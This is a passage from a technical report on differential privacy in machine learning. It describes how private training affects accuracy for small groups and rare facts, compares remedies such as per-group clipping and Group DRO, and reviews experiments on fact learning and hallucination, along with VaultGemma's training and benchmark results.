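Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested clipping and noise separately on the digits. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the rare eights from 97% to 93%, and so did noise alone. The two together lowered it to 77%.

Without clipping, the gradients from the eights were large enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping but no noise, they were small but still pointed the right way, so the network learned the eights slowly. With both, the average gradient from the eights was still about 110 times the clipping limit C in length after 60 passes through the data, which means the network was far from fitting them. Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, which together could push the model by at most about 2.3C, compared with about 28C for a common digit, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8C in every direction.

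The eights could still be learned despite the noise. Over 60 passes, 500 images can contribute up to 30,000C in a shared direction, while the accumulated noise in that direction is about 90C. Real gradients are much less aligned than this, but the margin is large enough to suggest that the training settings contributed to the low accuracy on eights.

A replication in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) supports this explanation. It used the same kind of network and the same digits, at ε = 6.55. Accuracy fell by 7 points on twos and by 68 points on eights, from 93% to 25%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was a fifth of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's. Raising the clipping limit from 1 to 5, which has nearly the same effect as a learning rate five times as high, raised accuracy on eights to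 82% at the same ε. Much of the 68-point loss therefore came from slow training, but even at the higher limit, eights lost 11 points while twos lost 1.5.

Better settings cannot help if a class is small enough. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left only 50 examples of the digit 8 in the data, the private network could not learn that digit at any ε below 10.

### Larger groups can lose more

Xu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict income from census records, using the Adult dataset from the US and the Dutch dataset from the Netherlands. In their experiments, private training did not always harm the smaller or less accurate group most. For the last version of the Dutch data, the researchers removed most of the women.

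| Dataset and ε | Group | Records | Ordinary accuracy | Change with privacy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 3.1 | Men | 30,527 | 76.1% | −7.4 |
| | Women | 14,695 | 91.2% | −2.8 |
| Dutch, 2.66 | Men | 30,273 | 80.1% | −15.3 |
| | Women | 30,147 | 77.4% | −4.7 |
| Dutch with fewer women, 3.29 | Men | 30,000 | 83.4% | −8.6 |
| | Women | 10,000 | 70.6% | −24.0 |

In the Adult data, men were the larger group and lost more accuracy. In the Dutch data, the two groups were almost the same size, but men lost three times as much accuracy as women. This happened even though the non-private model had been more accurate for men. After the researchers removed two thirds of the women, women lost almost three times as much as men. The number of records matters, but other differences between groups can outweigh it.

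Xu and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of emotion recognition by Mimansa Jaiswal and Emily Mower Provost, who found that privacy affected groups unequally but not in a consistent direction. That study seems to have used adversarial training to teach a model to hide personal attributes, so it provides little evidence about differential privacy.

### Separating the causes

Small groups often have unusual examples, large gradients and low accuracy under ordinary training, so a single comparison rarely shows which of these factors caused the drop in accuracy under private training.

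The effect of having few examples is the easiest to isolate. On the full set of digits, where every class had about 6,000 images, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell 9 points on twos and 7 on eights. The loss on eights became exceptional only after the researchers removed most of the eights. The Dutch data show the same effect for women, although the dataset's total size and ε also changed.

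Accuracy on a small class also depends on how hard the class is to recognize. Berrada and colleagues cut the number of cat images in CIFAR-10 to about 500 and trained a network from scratch at ε = 8. It classified about 75% of all test images correctly but never labeled an image "cat". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's network recognized 77% of eights after training on 500 of them at a slightly smaller ε. The networks and datasets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a cat is much harder to tell from a dog than an eight is from a two. When Berrada and colleagues kept half or about a quarter of the cats, their private model did about as well on cats as a non-private model with the same overall accuracy.

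Xu and colleagues consider long gradients the direct cause of unequal losses. They analyse a single batch with a simpler kind of noise. For a group with b records in the batch, the expected error in the group's average gradient is at most

(1/b) × [C/ε + total length removed by clipping]

Here ε applies to the single step. The first part is noise, which grows as the group gets smaller. The second part is the average length that clipping removes from the group's gradients, so it can be large even for a big group. This fits the Adult data, where men had much longer gradients than women by the end of private training.

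But poor learning also produces long gradients. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network without clipping or noise, the average gradient from the eights started at a length of 12 and fell below 1 as the network learned them. With clipping and noise, it stayed above 100. So we can't tell from a group's long gradients at the end of training what first kept the network from learning that group.

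Clipping also changes the direction of the combined update. Suppose one group's gradients have length 10 and another's have length 1. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, only the first group's gradients are shortened, so the update turns towards the second group's gradients. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 analysis by Esipova and colleagues identified this change of direction as the main cause of unequal losses.

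A group's low accuracy under ordinary training doesn't by itself explain well why the group loses more accuracy under private training. It correctly predicts the larger loss for men in the Adult data but makes the wrong prediction for the original Dutch data. Having few or difficult examples can lower a group's accuracy with or without privacy, so the pattern Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found could arise even if low accuracy doesn't cause the larger loss.

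A private model's lower overall accuracy can also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes. Berrada and colleagues compared a private CIFAR-10 model that was 81% accurate with an ordinary one that was 93% accurate, and found larger gaps in the private model. When they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80% accuracy, the gaps were similar to the private model's. In this test, which had equal numbers of images in each class, private training lowered accuracy on the hardest class no more than stopping early did.

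This result helps explain the gap, but it doesn't make the private model better for the people affected. A hospital choosing between private and ordinary training would not normally stop the ordinary model early. If private training lowers accuracy by 20 points for one group of patients and by 5 for another, it disadvantages the first group more, whatever the mechanism.

A single training run can also be misleading. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 models at each privacy level and found so much variation between runs that it was unclear which class did worst. In some runs, the model identified only about 45% of the cats, although about 82% of the images it labelled as cats were cats. Averaging each model's parameters over the course of training removed much of this variation.

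### Tuning, large batches and pretraining

Most early studies trained private models with settings chosen for ordinary training. According to Demelius and colleagues, de Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that private training need not widen gaps between groups if developers tune it separately. Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on six datasets at ε = 5, trying up to 384 combinations of settings for the private models.

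Private training using the best ordinary model's settings significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six datasets. Tuning the private models separately raised overall accuracy on all six and narrowed the gap on three, but it completely removed the extra gap on only one, a set of criminal records used to predict rearrest. It did not significantly narrow the gap on celebrity faces or digits. Settings that gave higher overall accuracy usually gave smaller gaps too, so tuning is worthwhile even though it weakens privacy.

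Demelius and colleagues did not fully test the best current methods. They used small networks and batches of 256 or 512, and they did not start from pretrained models. Berrada and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and started from a network pretrained on 14 million everyday images, which they fine-tuned on chest X-rays.

On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 X-rays, their model had an AUC of 79.5% at ε = 8, compared with 81.1% without privacy. They grouped patients by age, sex, race, insurance and some combinations of these, then compared each group's AUC with the AUC for all patients. Over 20 training runs, the private and ordinary models had similar gaps, and smaller groups did not do systematically worse under privacy, though their results varied more. Compared with the ordinary model, the private models had smaller maximum gaps by age and insurance but larger ones by race and sex.

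Groups with similar AUCs can still differ in accuracy. AUC reflects only how a model ranks patients, while accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates positive from negative results. Demelius and colleagues found that gaps between groups in AUC and accuracy can change independently. With the ordinary model's settings, private training widened the accuracy gap between men and women in the Adult data but not the AUC gap. In employment data, it widened the AUC gap between people with and without vision difficulties but not the accuracy gap. A hospital that uses a fixed threshold would therefore also need to compare missed diagnoses and false alarms across groups.

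*Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020), an earlier medical study, reported more pessimistic results. It trained private models to classify X-rays and to predict deaths from patient records over time. Accuracy fell steeply as privacy became stronger, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. According to Berrada and colleagues, the X-ray models showed no systematic difference in performance between the sexes. A group can have little influence on a model and still get accurate predictions if its X-rays resemble everyone else's.

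Pretraining doesn't always prevent private training from widening accuracy gaps between groups. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognize blond hair in about 163,000 celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. At ε ≈ 1, overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 93.2%, but the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 56 points to 77. Most of the blond people are women, so a model can do well on average by treating men as not blond. Private training probably made it harder for the model to learn the exceptions. Chest X-rays may have fewer such shortcuts, which could help explain why Berrada and colleagues found no general widening.

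### Remedies and what they cost

Xu and colleagues' remedy gives each group its own clipping limit:

group's limit = base limit × (1 + share of the group's gradients above the base limit / share of all gradients above it)

Groups with more long gradients get a higher clipping limit, so clipping removes less of what they contribute. On the unbalanced digits at ε = 6.55, this reduced the accuracy loss on eights from 68 points to 4 and the loss over all digits from 11 to 3. The higher limit explains part of the improvement. The limit for eights reached nearly 3, and with a limit of 3 for every digit, eights still lost 20 points. Most of the remaining improvement therefore came from giving the groups different limits.

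A drawback of this method is that it protects groups unequally. The noise has to cover the highest limit, so groups with lower limits get more protection than the stated ε requires. If one group's limit is 3 and another's is 1.5, the second group's effective ε is roughly half as large. The group that private training would have harmed most gets the weakest guarantee, though it still meets the stated ε. Developers also need to know which group each record belongs to. Kulynych and colleagues could not get good overall accuracy with the method on most of their datasets.

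Giving more weight to small groups without considering their gradients works less well. When Xu and colleagues tried this as a baseline on the digits, it equalized the accuracy losses at 15 points, partly by doubling the loss on twos. It made no difference on the Adult data, where group size was not the main problem.

Kulynych and colleagues instead used importance sampling, which puts records from small groups into batches more often. This has little effect in ordinary training, but in a network trained with differential privacy, better accuracy on a group's training data should carry over to new data.

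On celebrity photographs, with ε between 2 and 12, importance sampling reduced the accuracy gap by 40 to 60 points and overall accuracy by about 8 points. The loss of overall accuracy grows quickly for very small groups, because each record's privacy depends on how often it enters a batch. If one of two groups makes up 1% of the records, giving both equal space in each batch means picking each record in the small group about 50 times as often as under uniform sampling. Since ε grows roughly in proportion to the sampling rate, keeping the same guarantee could take up to 50 times as much noise, which affects both groups. Kulynych and colleagues saw a large loss of overall accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and attribute it to a very small group.

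Another approach, Group DRO, trains the model to minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Hansen and colleagues found that it worked much better with private training on the celebrity photographs. At ε ≈ 1, it reduced the gap from 51 points to 6, but overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%. They suggest that Group DRO works only if the model is kept from fitting its training data too closely, and that the noise helps do this.

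The reported gap between groups was smaller with private training on four of five datasets, but for blog posts it fell only from 7.8 points to 7.7 at ε ≈ 1, well within the variation between runs. For US product reviews, the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.90 to 0.34. A model that performs poorly for every group can have a small gap, so developers need to check the accuracy of the worst-off group as well as the gap.

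Developers who don't know which group each record belongs to can use DPSGD-Global-Adapt, from Esipova and colleagues. It scales all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones, so the combined update keeps its direction. In Demelius and colleagues' tests with tuned settings, it narrowed the accuracy gap significantly on celebrity faces and digits but not on the other four datasets, and it rarely made results worse.

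Berrada and colleagues cite a comparison on an unbalanced set of digits in which eights were rare. The eights did much better with PATE, the method based on teacher models' votes, than with DP-SGD. But PATE divides the rare examples among its teachers. With 100 teachers, for example, each would get about five of the 500 eights, which may be enough to learn a simple digit but not a rare disease or an unfamiliar dialect.

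### Dialects and less common languages

The text experiments described here provide little evidence about current language models. The only dialect test is Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, with its added emoji, and none of the experiments covers a low-resource language (one with little available text). Hansen and colleagues used a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, to classify blog posts and reviews. With the usual training method, stronger privacy widened the gaps between groups defined by the writers' age and gender. In UK reviews, the gap in F1 score grew from about 2 points to 4 at ε ≈ 1. These small classification gaps do not show whether a private model can write fluently in a minority dialect.

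The earlier estimate for VaultGemma suggests that a large private model could learn the basics of a fairly rare language. A language that made up 0.001% of the 12.7 billion training sequences would appear in about 127,000 of them, far more than the 48 perfectly aligned sequences needed to match the noise. Common words and basic grammar would recur throughout these sequences, but a word found in one of every 10,000 would appear in only about 13, and the model might not learn it. Related languages could help by sharing vocabulary and grammar. Clipping could make learning harder if unfamiliar text produces long gradients. A fair test would compare private and ordinary models on the same languages and dialects, with separate scores for common and rare words.

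## Learning facts of known frequency

To find out how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it, researchers train models on facts that no model could already have learned and count the records that contain each one. Two groups published such experiments in 2026, and in both, private models failed to learn facts that appeared in dozens or hundreds of records, even at privacy budgets too large to guarantee meaningful protection.

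### Invented creatures and fresh news

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) introduces two collections of about 200,000 records each. The first describes 600 invented creatures modelled on Pokémon, in encyclopedia entries, field notes and comparisons that mention traits such as type, height and fighting strength. Each tested fact appears in about 200 records for 480 of the creatures, and in only one record for the other 120. The second consists of news articles from September 2025, which the tested models had not seen. One question is who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan, and at least 648 of the articles support the answer.

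The team tested two methods of private training on two sizes of Gemma 3, an open Google model. In direct training, the model learns from the real records with DP-SGD. In the synthetic route, a privately trained model generates a new collection of text, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on that text without further noise. Synthetic text appeals to hospitals and companies because they can share it freely without weakening the privacy guarantee, a result of the post-processing property. The same original model was used to generate the text and to learn from it, so no knowledge could come from a stronger model.

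The table shows the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on short questions. Each news question has at least 200 supporting articles. Numbers in brackets come from the paper's main text and differ from those in its detailed tables.

| Training | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real records, no privacy | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic text, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 3.8% (13.7%) | 25.9% (20.6%) |
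| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 2.9% (3.9%) | 19.6% (5.8%) |
| Real records, ε = 100 | 4.3% | 27.5% |
| Real records, ε = 10 | 2.5% | 21.3% |

The news scores in the detailed tables are probably correct. They agree with the paper's breakdown by number of supporting articles, whereas a score of 5.8% would put the trained model far below the untrained one. For the creatures, 13.7% matches a more lenient score that the tables give for a different pair of models. With either set of numbers, private training eliminated most of the gain from ordinary training.

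The formal guarantee does not explain this loss, just as it did not explain the results for repeated secrets in Noor and colleagues' test. At ε = 10, with the δ used here, the general group privacy bound no longer limits anything once three records state a fact. At ε = 100, the guarantee offers no meaningful protection even for a single record.

The facts that appear in only one record reveal little about the effect of private training, because the model barely learned them even with ordinary training. After ordinary training on the real records, it answered 5.0% of the questions about these facts correctly, compared with 0.9% before training and 0.8% after training on private synthetic text. The ordinary run made fewer than two passes through the data, so the model saw each of these facts only once or twice.

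Ordinary models generally learn little from a few mentions of a fact. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia, after labelling the people, places and things mentioned in every passage. The models correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects. They correctly answered 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together in the training data. If a private model fails to learn a rare fact, that is therefore evidence about the effect of privacy only if an ordinary model learned the fact from the same data.

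### How much coverage a news fact needs

Support counts vary widely in the news collection, so it shows how accuracy changes with a fact's support count. Liu and colleagues report results for all questions above a given count, and subtracting one group from the next gives the accuracy within each range. The figures are again for the larger model, and the private columns are for synthetic text.

| Supporting articles | Questions | Untrained | Private, ε = 10 | Private, ε = 100 | Real articles |
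|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 855 | 4.6% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 43.0% |
| 200–399 | 294 | 13.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% | 58.5% |
| 400–599 | 133 | 12.8% | 21.8% | 25.6% | 75.9% |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16.5% | 20.3% | 36.7% | 92.4% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7% | 40.7% | 63.0% | 88.9% |

For facts found in fewer than 400 articles, private text added almost nothing to what the untrained model could guess. Liu and colleagues say it starts to help at about 600 articles, but the exact threshold is uncertain because the upper ranges contain few questions. At ε = 10, the model correctly answered 29 of the 133 questions in the 400–599 range, compared with 17 for the untrained model. In the next range, it answered only 16 correctly, compared with 13.

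The support counts are also rough and may be too low, because the team checked only the 1,000 articles most similar to each question. Heavily covered stories may differ from others in more than frequency. For example, their main characters are often famous, and related articles can make an answer easier to infer. The creature collection avoids these problems because the team controlled how often each fact appeared, but they tested private training on it only with facts that appeared in one record or in about 200.

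### Private synthetic text keeps the style better than the facts

Private synthetic text can resemble the original but lack its facts. Liu and colleagues measured the resemblance with MAUVE, a score for how closely two collections of text match in style and subject. Two separate parts of the real creature collection scored 0.87 against each other. Text from the larger non-private model scored 0.83 against the real collection, and text written at ε = 10 scored 0.73, even though the facts had almost entirely disappeared from it. On the news, the score fell much further, from 0.74 to 0.43, so private training damaged the style there as well.

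Earlier evaluations of private synthetic text often missed the lost facts because they tested skills the model already had. A common test is classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The instruction-tuned version of the larger Gemma model got 94.2% of these right with no further training, 95.9% after training on private synthetic reviews at ε = 10, and 97.0% after training on real ones. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that synthetic text carries new knowledge.

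Most of the facts were lost during private training, before the model wrote any synthetic text. Direct private training scored about the same as using synthetic text from a privately trained model, while synthetic text from a non-private model preserved nearly all the creature facts. Better ways of generating synthetic text would therefore not solve the main problem.

Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping is partly responsible. The model predicts names and numbers poorly, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks most. But clipping scales a record's whole gradient by one factor, so within an article it shrinks the part about style as much as the part about facts. It could still hinder the learning of facts by giving less weight to articles with many details that are hard to predict. The noise is a simpler explanation. Every creature article contributes to the gradient signal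 for the style, while only one in a thousand contains a particular fact, so the signal for the style is far stronger relative to the noise.

Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and gave the private runs about five times the computation of the ordinary ones, but they used batches of at most 512 records for the private runs. De and colleagues got their best image results with batches of 16,384, so much larger batches might have preserved more.

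They also tested Private Evolution, which produces synthetic text without training on the private records. An existing language model generates candidate texts, a noisy comparison with the private records selects the closest ones, and the model rewrites those for the next round. With the smaller Gemma model at ε = 10, this gave 0.2% accuracy on the creatures and 9.2% on the news, both slightly below the untrained model. The selection step can only choose among texts the model can produce, and a model whose training data never mentioned a creature has almost no chance of producing its correct height, weight and abilities.

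### New Wikipedia articles

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested what claims a private model makes in open-ended writing, which short questions do not show. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Most were older articles that GPT-J had probably seen already, but 231 were science articles created after 2020 and 124 were articles about AI, mostly on products that did not exist before then.

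Each model then wrote articles from the titles alone. A language model split these articles into claims and checked each one against the real Wikipedia article. The table gives the average share of claims that the real article supported. The last column covers 250 older articles that were probably in GPT-J's original training data but not in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | AI | Science | Older articles |
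|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 32.9% | 52.1% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only | 30.3% | 52.6% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% | 29.5% |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% | 30.6% |

Private training made the model less accurate than ordinary training did, but the differences are small because ordinary training itself added little. The model fine-tuned only on older articles is a useful baseline because it was also trained on Wikipedia's format. Compared with that model, ordinary training on all the articles gained 7.4 points on AI and 3.5 on science, while private training gained between 0.9 and 3.5 points. There is no clear evidence that the private models were less accurate than if they had never seen the new articles.

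The gap between the models was larger in human ratings than in the automatic scores. Five computer science graduate students rated claims about 30 AI topics, chosen so that the private model (ε = 16) and the ordinary one both had high automatic scores or both had low ones. On the high-scoring topics, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The students judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims and 43% of the private model's to be true. On the low-scoring topics, the source supported 19% and 9%, while the share of true claims was about the same. The automatic checker's judgments of whether the source supported a claim often differed from the students', especially for the private model. The small differences in automatic scores may therefore understate the private model's disadvantage, although 30 topics are too few to say by how much.

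Knowledge from ordinary pretraining survived private fine-tuning. On the older articles, all the models scored within about a point of one another, whatever their privacy budget. This is consistent with the use of low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so the noise affected only the added parameters. Private fine-tuning of every parameter might damage existing knowledge more.

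### Why an unlearned fact becomes a false statement

The private models wrote nearly as much as the ordinary one, with about 10 claims per AI article at ε = 8 compared with 11 without privacy. Thousands of encyclopedia articles explain what something is, who made it and how it works, so the models learned this format despite the noise. They supply the details it calls for even when they have not learned them, instead of leaving them out.

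Ramesh and colleagues asked the models for an article on AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that designs algorithms. The ordinary model wrongly described it as a tool for generating molecular structures, while both private models described a video game with weapons and an invented studio. Private models also tended to repeat false claims across separate attempts at the same article. On AI topics, the private model at ε = 8 made 34 recurring supported claims for every 100 recurring unsupported ones, while the ordinary model made 49.

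Part of the reason is that a smaller privacy budget flattens the probabilities from which a model chooses each token. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of the total probability at each position, and the number grew as the budget shrank. Flatter probabilities make wrong words more likely, much like raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random.

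Unlike raising the temperature, private training can change the order of the tokens. Ramesh and colleagues compared the sets of tokens that made up the top 90% in the private and ordinary models. At ε = 16, the overlap (1 for identical sets) was 0.71 on older articles and 0.62 on new ones. They suggest that, on new material, private training shifts probability towards incorrect words. But the ordinary model had learned from the new articles, so the overlap would fall there even if the private model's ranking had not changed. In either case, if a wrong word ranks first, always choosing the most likely word will still produce a false statement.

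A theorem that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024 explains why even a well-trained model makes some false statements. In the form that Ramesh and colleagues give,

share of false statements ≳ monofact rate − miscalibration

The monofact rate is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It estimates the total probability of facts that are missing from the data. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, must assign that much probability to statements it wasn't trained on. The training data don't show which of these statements are true, so most of the ones the model generates are false. If the monofact rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, about 20% or more of its factual statements will be false. An overconfident model that only repeats its training data can make fewer false statements, which is why the formula subtracts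 miscalibration.

Privacy noise makes a model less calibrated, which lowers the theorem's minimum for falsehoods, so the theorem alone does not imply that noise increases them. The effect depends on where the misplaced probability goes. Ramesh and colleagues examined this with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. They invented statements that link a person, a food and a place, with 25,000 possible combinations, 2,000 of them true. The model learned from 200 examples by counting which word followed which, and then generated 3,000 statements.

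Duplicating selected training facts made the model overconfident about them and modestly reduced the share of false statements. Adding random noise to all the counts increased that share, and more noise increased it further, because the noise gave positive counts to pairs of a person and a food that were not in the training data. With 40 people and 25 foods, there are 1,000 possible pairs, and 200 examples can cover at most 200 of them. The noise is positive half the time, and the team set negative counts to zero, so a rough estimate is that 400 or more unseen pairs end up with a positive count. Only 8% of all possible statements are true, so most of these pairs are false. DP-SGD adds noise to gradients, not word counts, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how untargeted noise can move probability from known facts to unsupported statements.

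### Invented facts repeated up to 60 times

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a private model must see a fact to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass through the data, with five facts at each frequency, and training lasted 15 passes. They counted a frequency as sufficient if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%.

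Without privacy, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn even facts repeated that often. For ε = 1,311, the paper gives a threshold of 30 repetitions in one passage and 7 in another. Seven fits better, because the paper also gives 30 for a randomly initialized GPT-2 and describes a stark gap between the two models. At ε below about 1,311, the randomly initialized model learned no facts at any tested frequency. Pretraining therefore seems to help a private model learn new facts, although each threshold is imprecise because there were only five facts at each frequency.

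The test was also easier than answering a question. Every repetition used the same wording, and the prompt was the beginning of the training sentence, so a model could pass by completing memorized text. Answering a reworded question would probably require more repetitions or more varied records.

These thresholds are far higher than the earlier signal-to-noise estimate implies. At ε = 30, 30 copies of a fact could push the model by up to 450 times the clipping limit C in one direction over the whole run, while the noise in that direction adds up to only about 6C. The pretrained model still failed to learn those facts. The estimate covers only the direction that helps with one fact, but the noise also disturbs every other trained parameter. The 48 sequences calculated for VaultGemma are therefore better read as an optimistic minimum.

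### Why the thresholds do not transfer

GPT-2 learned facts from 60 records at ε = 30, while the larger and newer Gemma model failed to learn facts from about 200 records at ε = 100. These results do not conflict, because the training setups differed so much.

| | Creature facts (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-2 facts (Ramesh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the data | About 200,000 | 580 |
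| Records stating one fact | About 200 | 60 |
| Share of the data | 0.1% | 10% |
| Batch size | Up to 512 | 64 |
| Average number in a batch | At most 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Training steps | 3,000 | About 136 |
| One record | A short article | One sentence |

An average GPT-2 batch contained six or seven copies of the most frequent fact. Their gradients all pointed in the same direction, while noise was added only once per batch. A given creature fact appeared in at most about one of every two batches. When a developer adds unrelated records to a dataset, the records supporting a fact make up a smaller share of each batch. The developer can also use less noise for the same ε, so the overall effect depends on how they adjust the batch size and the number of steps.

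The same ε can also correspond to different amounts of noise, depending on the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ. Both teams used the same rule to set δ from the number of records, which gives about 0.0009 for the GPT-2 data and 0.0000017 for the creature data.

The privacy unit also affects how well a model learns a fact. Each GPT-2 training record contained a single fact, so the record's whole clipped gradient could help teach that fact. A creature article often states several facts, which share one clipped gradient. If a developer protected news outlets instead of articles, 600 articles from 50 outlets would count as 50 records.

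Model size and prior knowledge also affect how much a model learns. The larger Gemma model usually learned more of the news facts than the smaller one, and all of these models are small by current standards. Neither 60 nor 600 records is therefore a general threshold, whether for a patient's diagnosis or for the hazardous facts discussed in a later section.

### Rare facts in 4-bit training

Noise that isn't added for privacy can also slow the learning of rare facts. Developers can save computation by training with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but this introduces rounding errors into each gradient. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how these errors affect small language models trained from scratch. They invented people whose biographies appeared between 1 and 256 times, with varied wording and sentence order, and tested how many appearances the model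 needed to recall details such as a person's employer.

With NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, the model needed 1.32 times as many appearances as with 16-bit training when the data contained only biographies, and 1.52 times as many when biographies made up about 7% of a collection of web text. The validation loss (the loss on new text) was only 0.5% and 2% higher, respectively.

Once a model has learned the common facts, the delay in learning rarer ones hardly changes the average loss, because the common facts appear far more often. Lu and Zhang divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The most frequent group accounts for half of all the fact tokens, and the top two groups for three quarters.

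The similarity to private training extends to the cause of the delay. Lu and Zhang reproduced the delay caused by rounding error in the backward pass (the stage that computes gradients) by adding random noise, matched to that error, to ordinary 16-bit gradients. They trained with Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Noise makes the gradients look larger, so Adam takes smaller steps, and the noise also replaces part of the useful signal in each step. In experiments with stronger noise, the effect of the smaller steps faded during training, while the loss of signal caused about two thirds of the delay that remained at the end. A higher learning rate did not remove this remaining delay, because it enlarges the signal and the noise together.

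Private training adds clipping and usually much more noise than 4-bit training, and it delayed learning more. In the news experiment, the model trained on synthetic text at ε = 100 correctly answered 37% of questions that had 600–799 supporting articles. The model trained on real articles correctly answered 43% of questions that had fewer than 200. This suggests that private training slowed learning by a factor of at least 3, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for 4-bit training. Rounding errors also provide no privacy guarantee, because their size isn't tied to a limit on one record's influence.

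For the larger Gemma model, validation loss on the news was 19% higher at ε = 10 than without privacy. But the loss varied little between privacy budgets. It rose by about 1% from ε = 100 to ε = 10, while accuracy on facts with at least 800 supporting articles fell from 57% to 31% in direct private training. A developer choosing between those budgets would need to test facts of known frequency, because the loss is almost the same for both.

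## Measurements on released and deployed private models

The controlled experiments used small datasets, so they don't show what a private model learns from trillions of tokens. VaultGemma, the open model that Google pretrained with differential privacy, gives some evidence. Anyone can test it, but outsiders cannot see its training data or count how many records support a given fact. Google also uses much smaller private models in its phone keyboard, where millions of people use them every day.

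### How Google trained VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, in September 2025. Google trained it on the data mixture assembled for Gemma 2, a model trained without differential privacy. The mixture contains 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and science articles. Google had already filtered out some personal information and some text that a model might reproduce, so VaultGemma has some protection besides privacy noise.

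The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to each 1,024-token sequence, with repeats counted separately. Documents from most sources entered the training mixture fewer than three times, and the maximum was seven. The guarantee doesn't cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which Google had built without differential privacy for earlier models.

According to *VaultGemma*, the short sequences reduced computation enough to allow very large batches. Google used 2,048 chips, each processing four sequences at a time, 64 times per update. Each batch could therefore hold 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the average batch size of about 518,000. Google drew each batch at random, as the privacy proof assumes, then padded or trimmed it to a fixed size and accounted for this in the privacy calculation.

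Google's model card describes VaultGemma as the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy at the time of its release. No larger model pretrained this way, open or closed, seems to have appeared since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk by one of VaultGemma's developers, still uses it as the example of private training at production scale.

### Benchmark scores

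Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer ordinary model of about the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. All the tests in the table except TriviaQA are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so a model can score well above zero by guessing. To correct for this, the last column subtracts the guessing score from VaultGemma's and Gemma 3's results and gives VaultGemma's remainder as a share of Gemma 3's.

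| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Share of Gemma 3's score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, free answers) | 0% | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% | 28% |
| ARC-C (hard school science) | 25% | 26.45% | 38.31% | 39.78% | 11% |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 25% | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% | 58% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation) | 25% | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% | 39% |
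| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 68.00% | 77.37% | 70.51% | 66% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33% | 46.16% | 49.28% | Not reported | 80% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 50% | 62.04% | 68.75% | 61.80% | 64% |

VaultGemma scores 28.5 points below Gemma 3 on TriviaQA but only 9.4 points below it on PIQA. Correcting for guessing weakens the case that private training removes knowledge and spares reasoning. Random guessing scores 50% on PIQA, so although VaultGemma's score is 88% of Gemma 3's, its margin above chance is only 66% of Gemma 3's. On ARC-C, which requires reasoning as well as knowledge, VaultGemma keeps a smaller share of Gemma 3's margin than it does on TriviaQA, and its score on the 1,172 test questions is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

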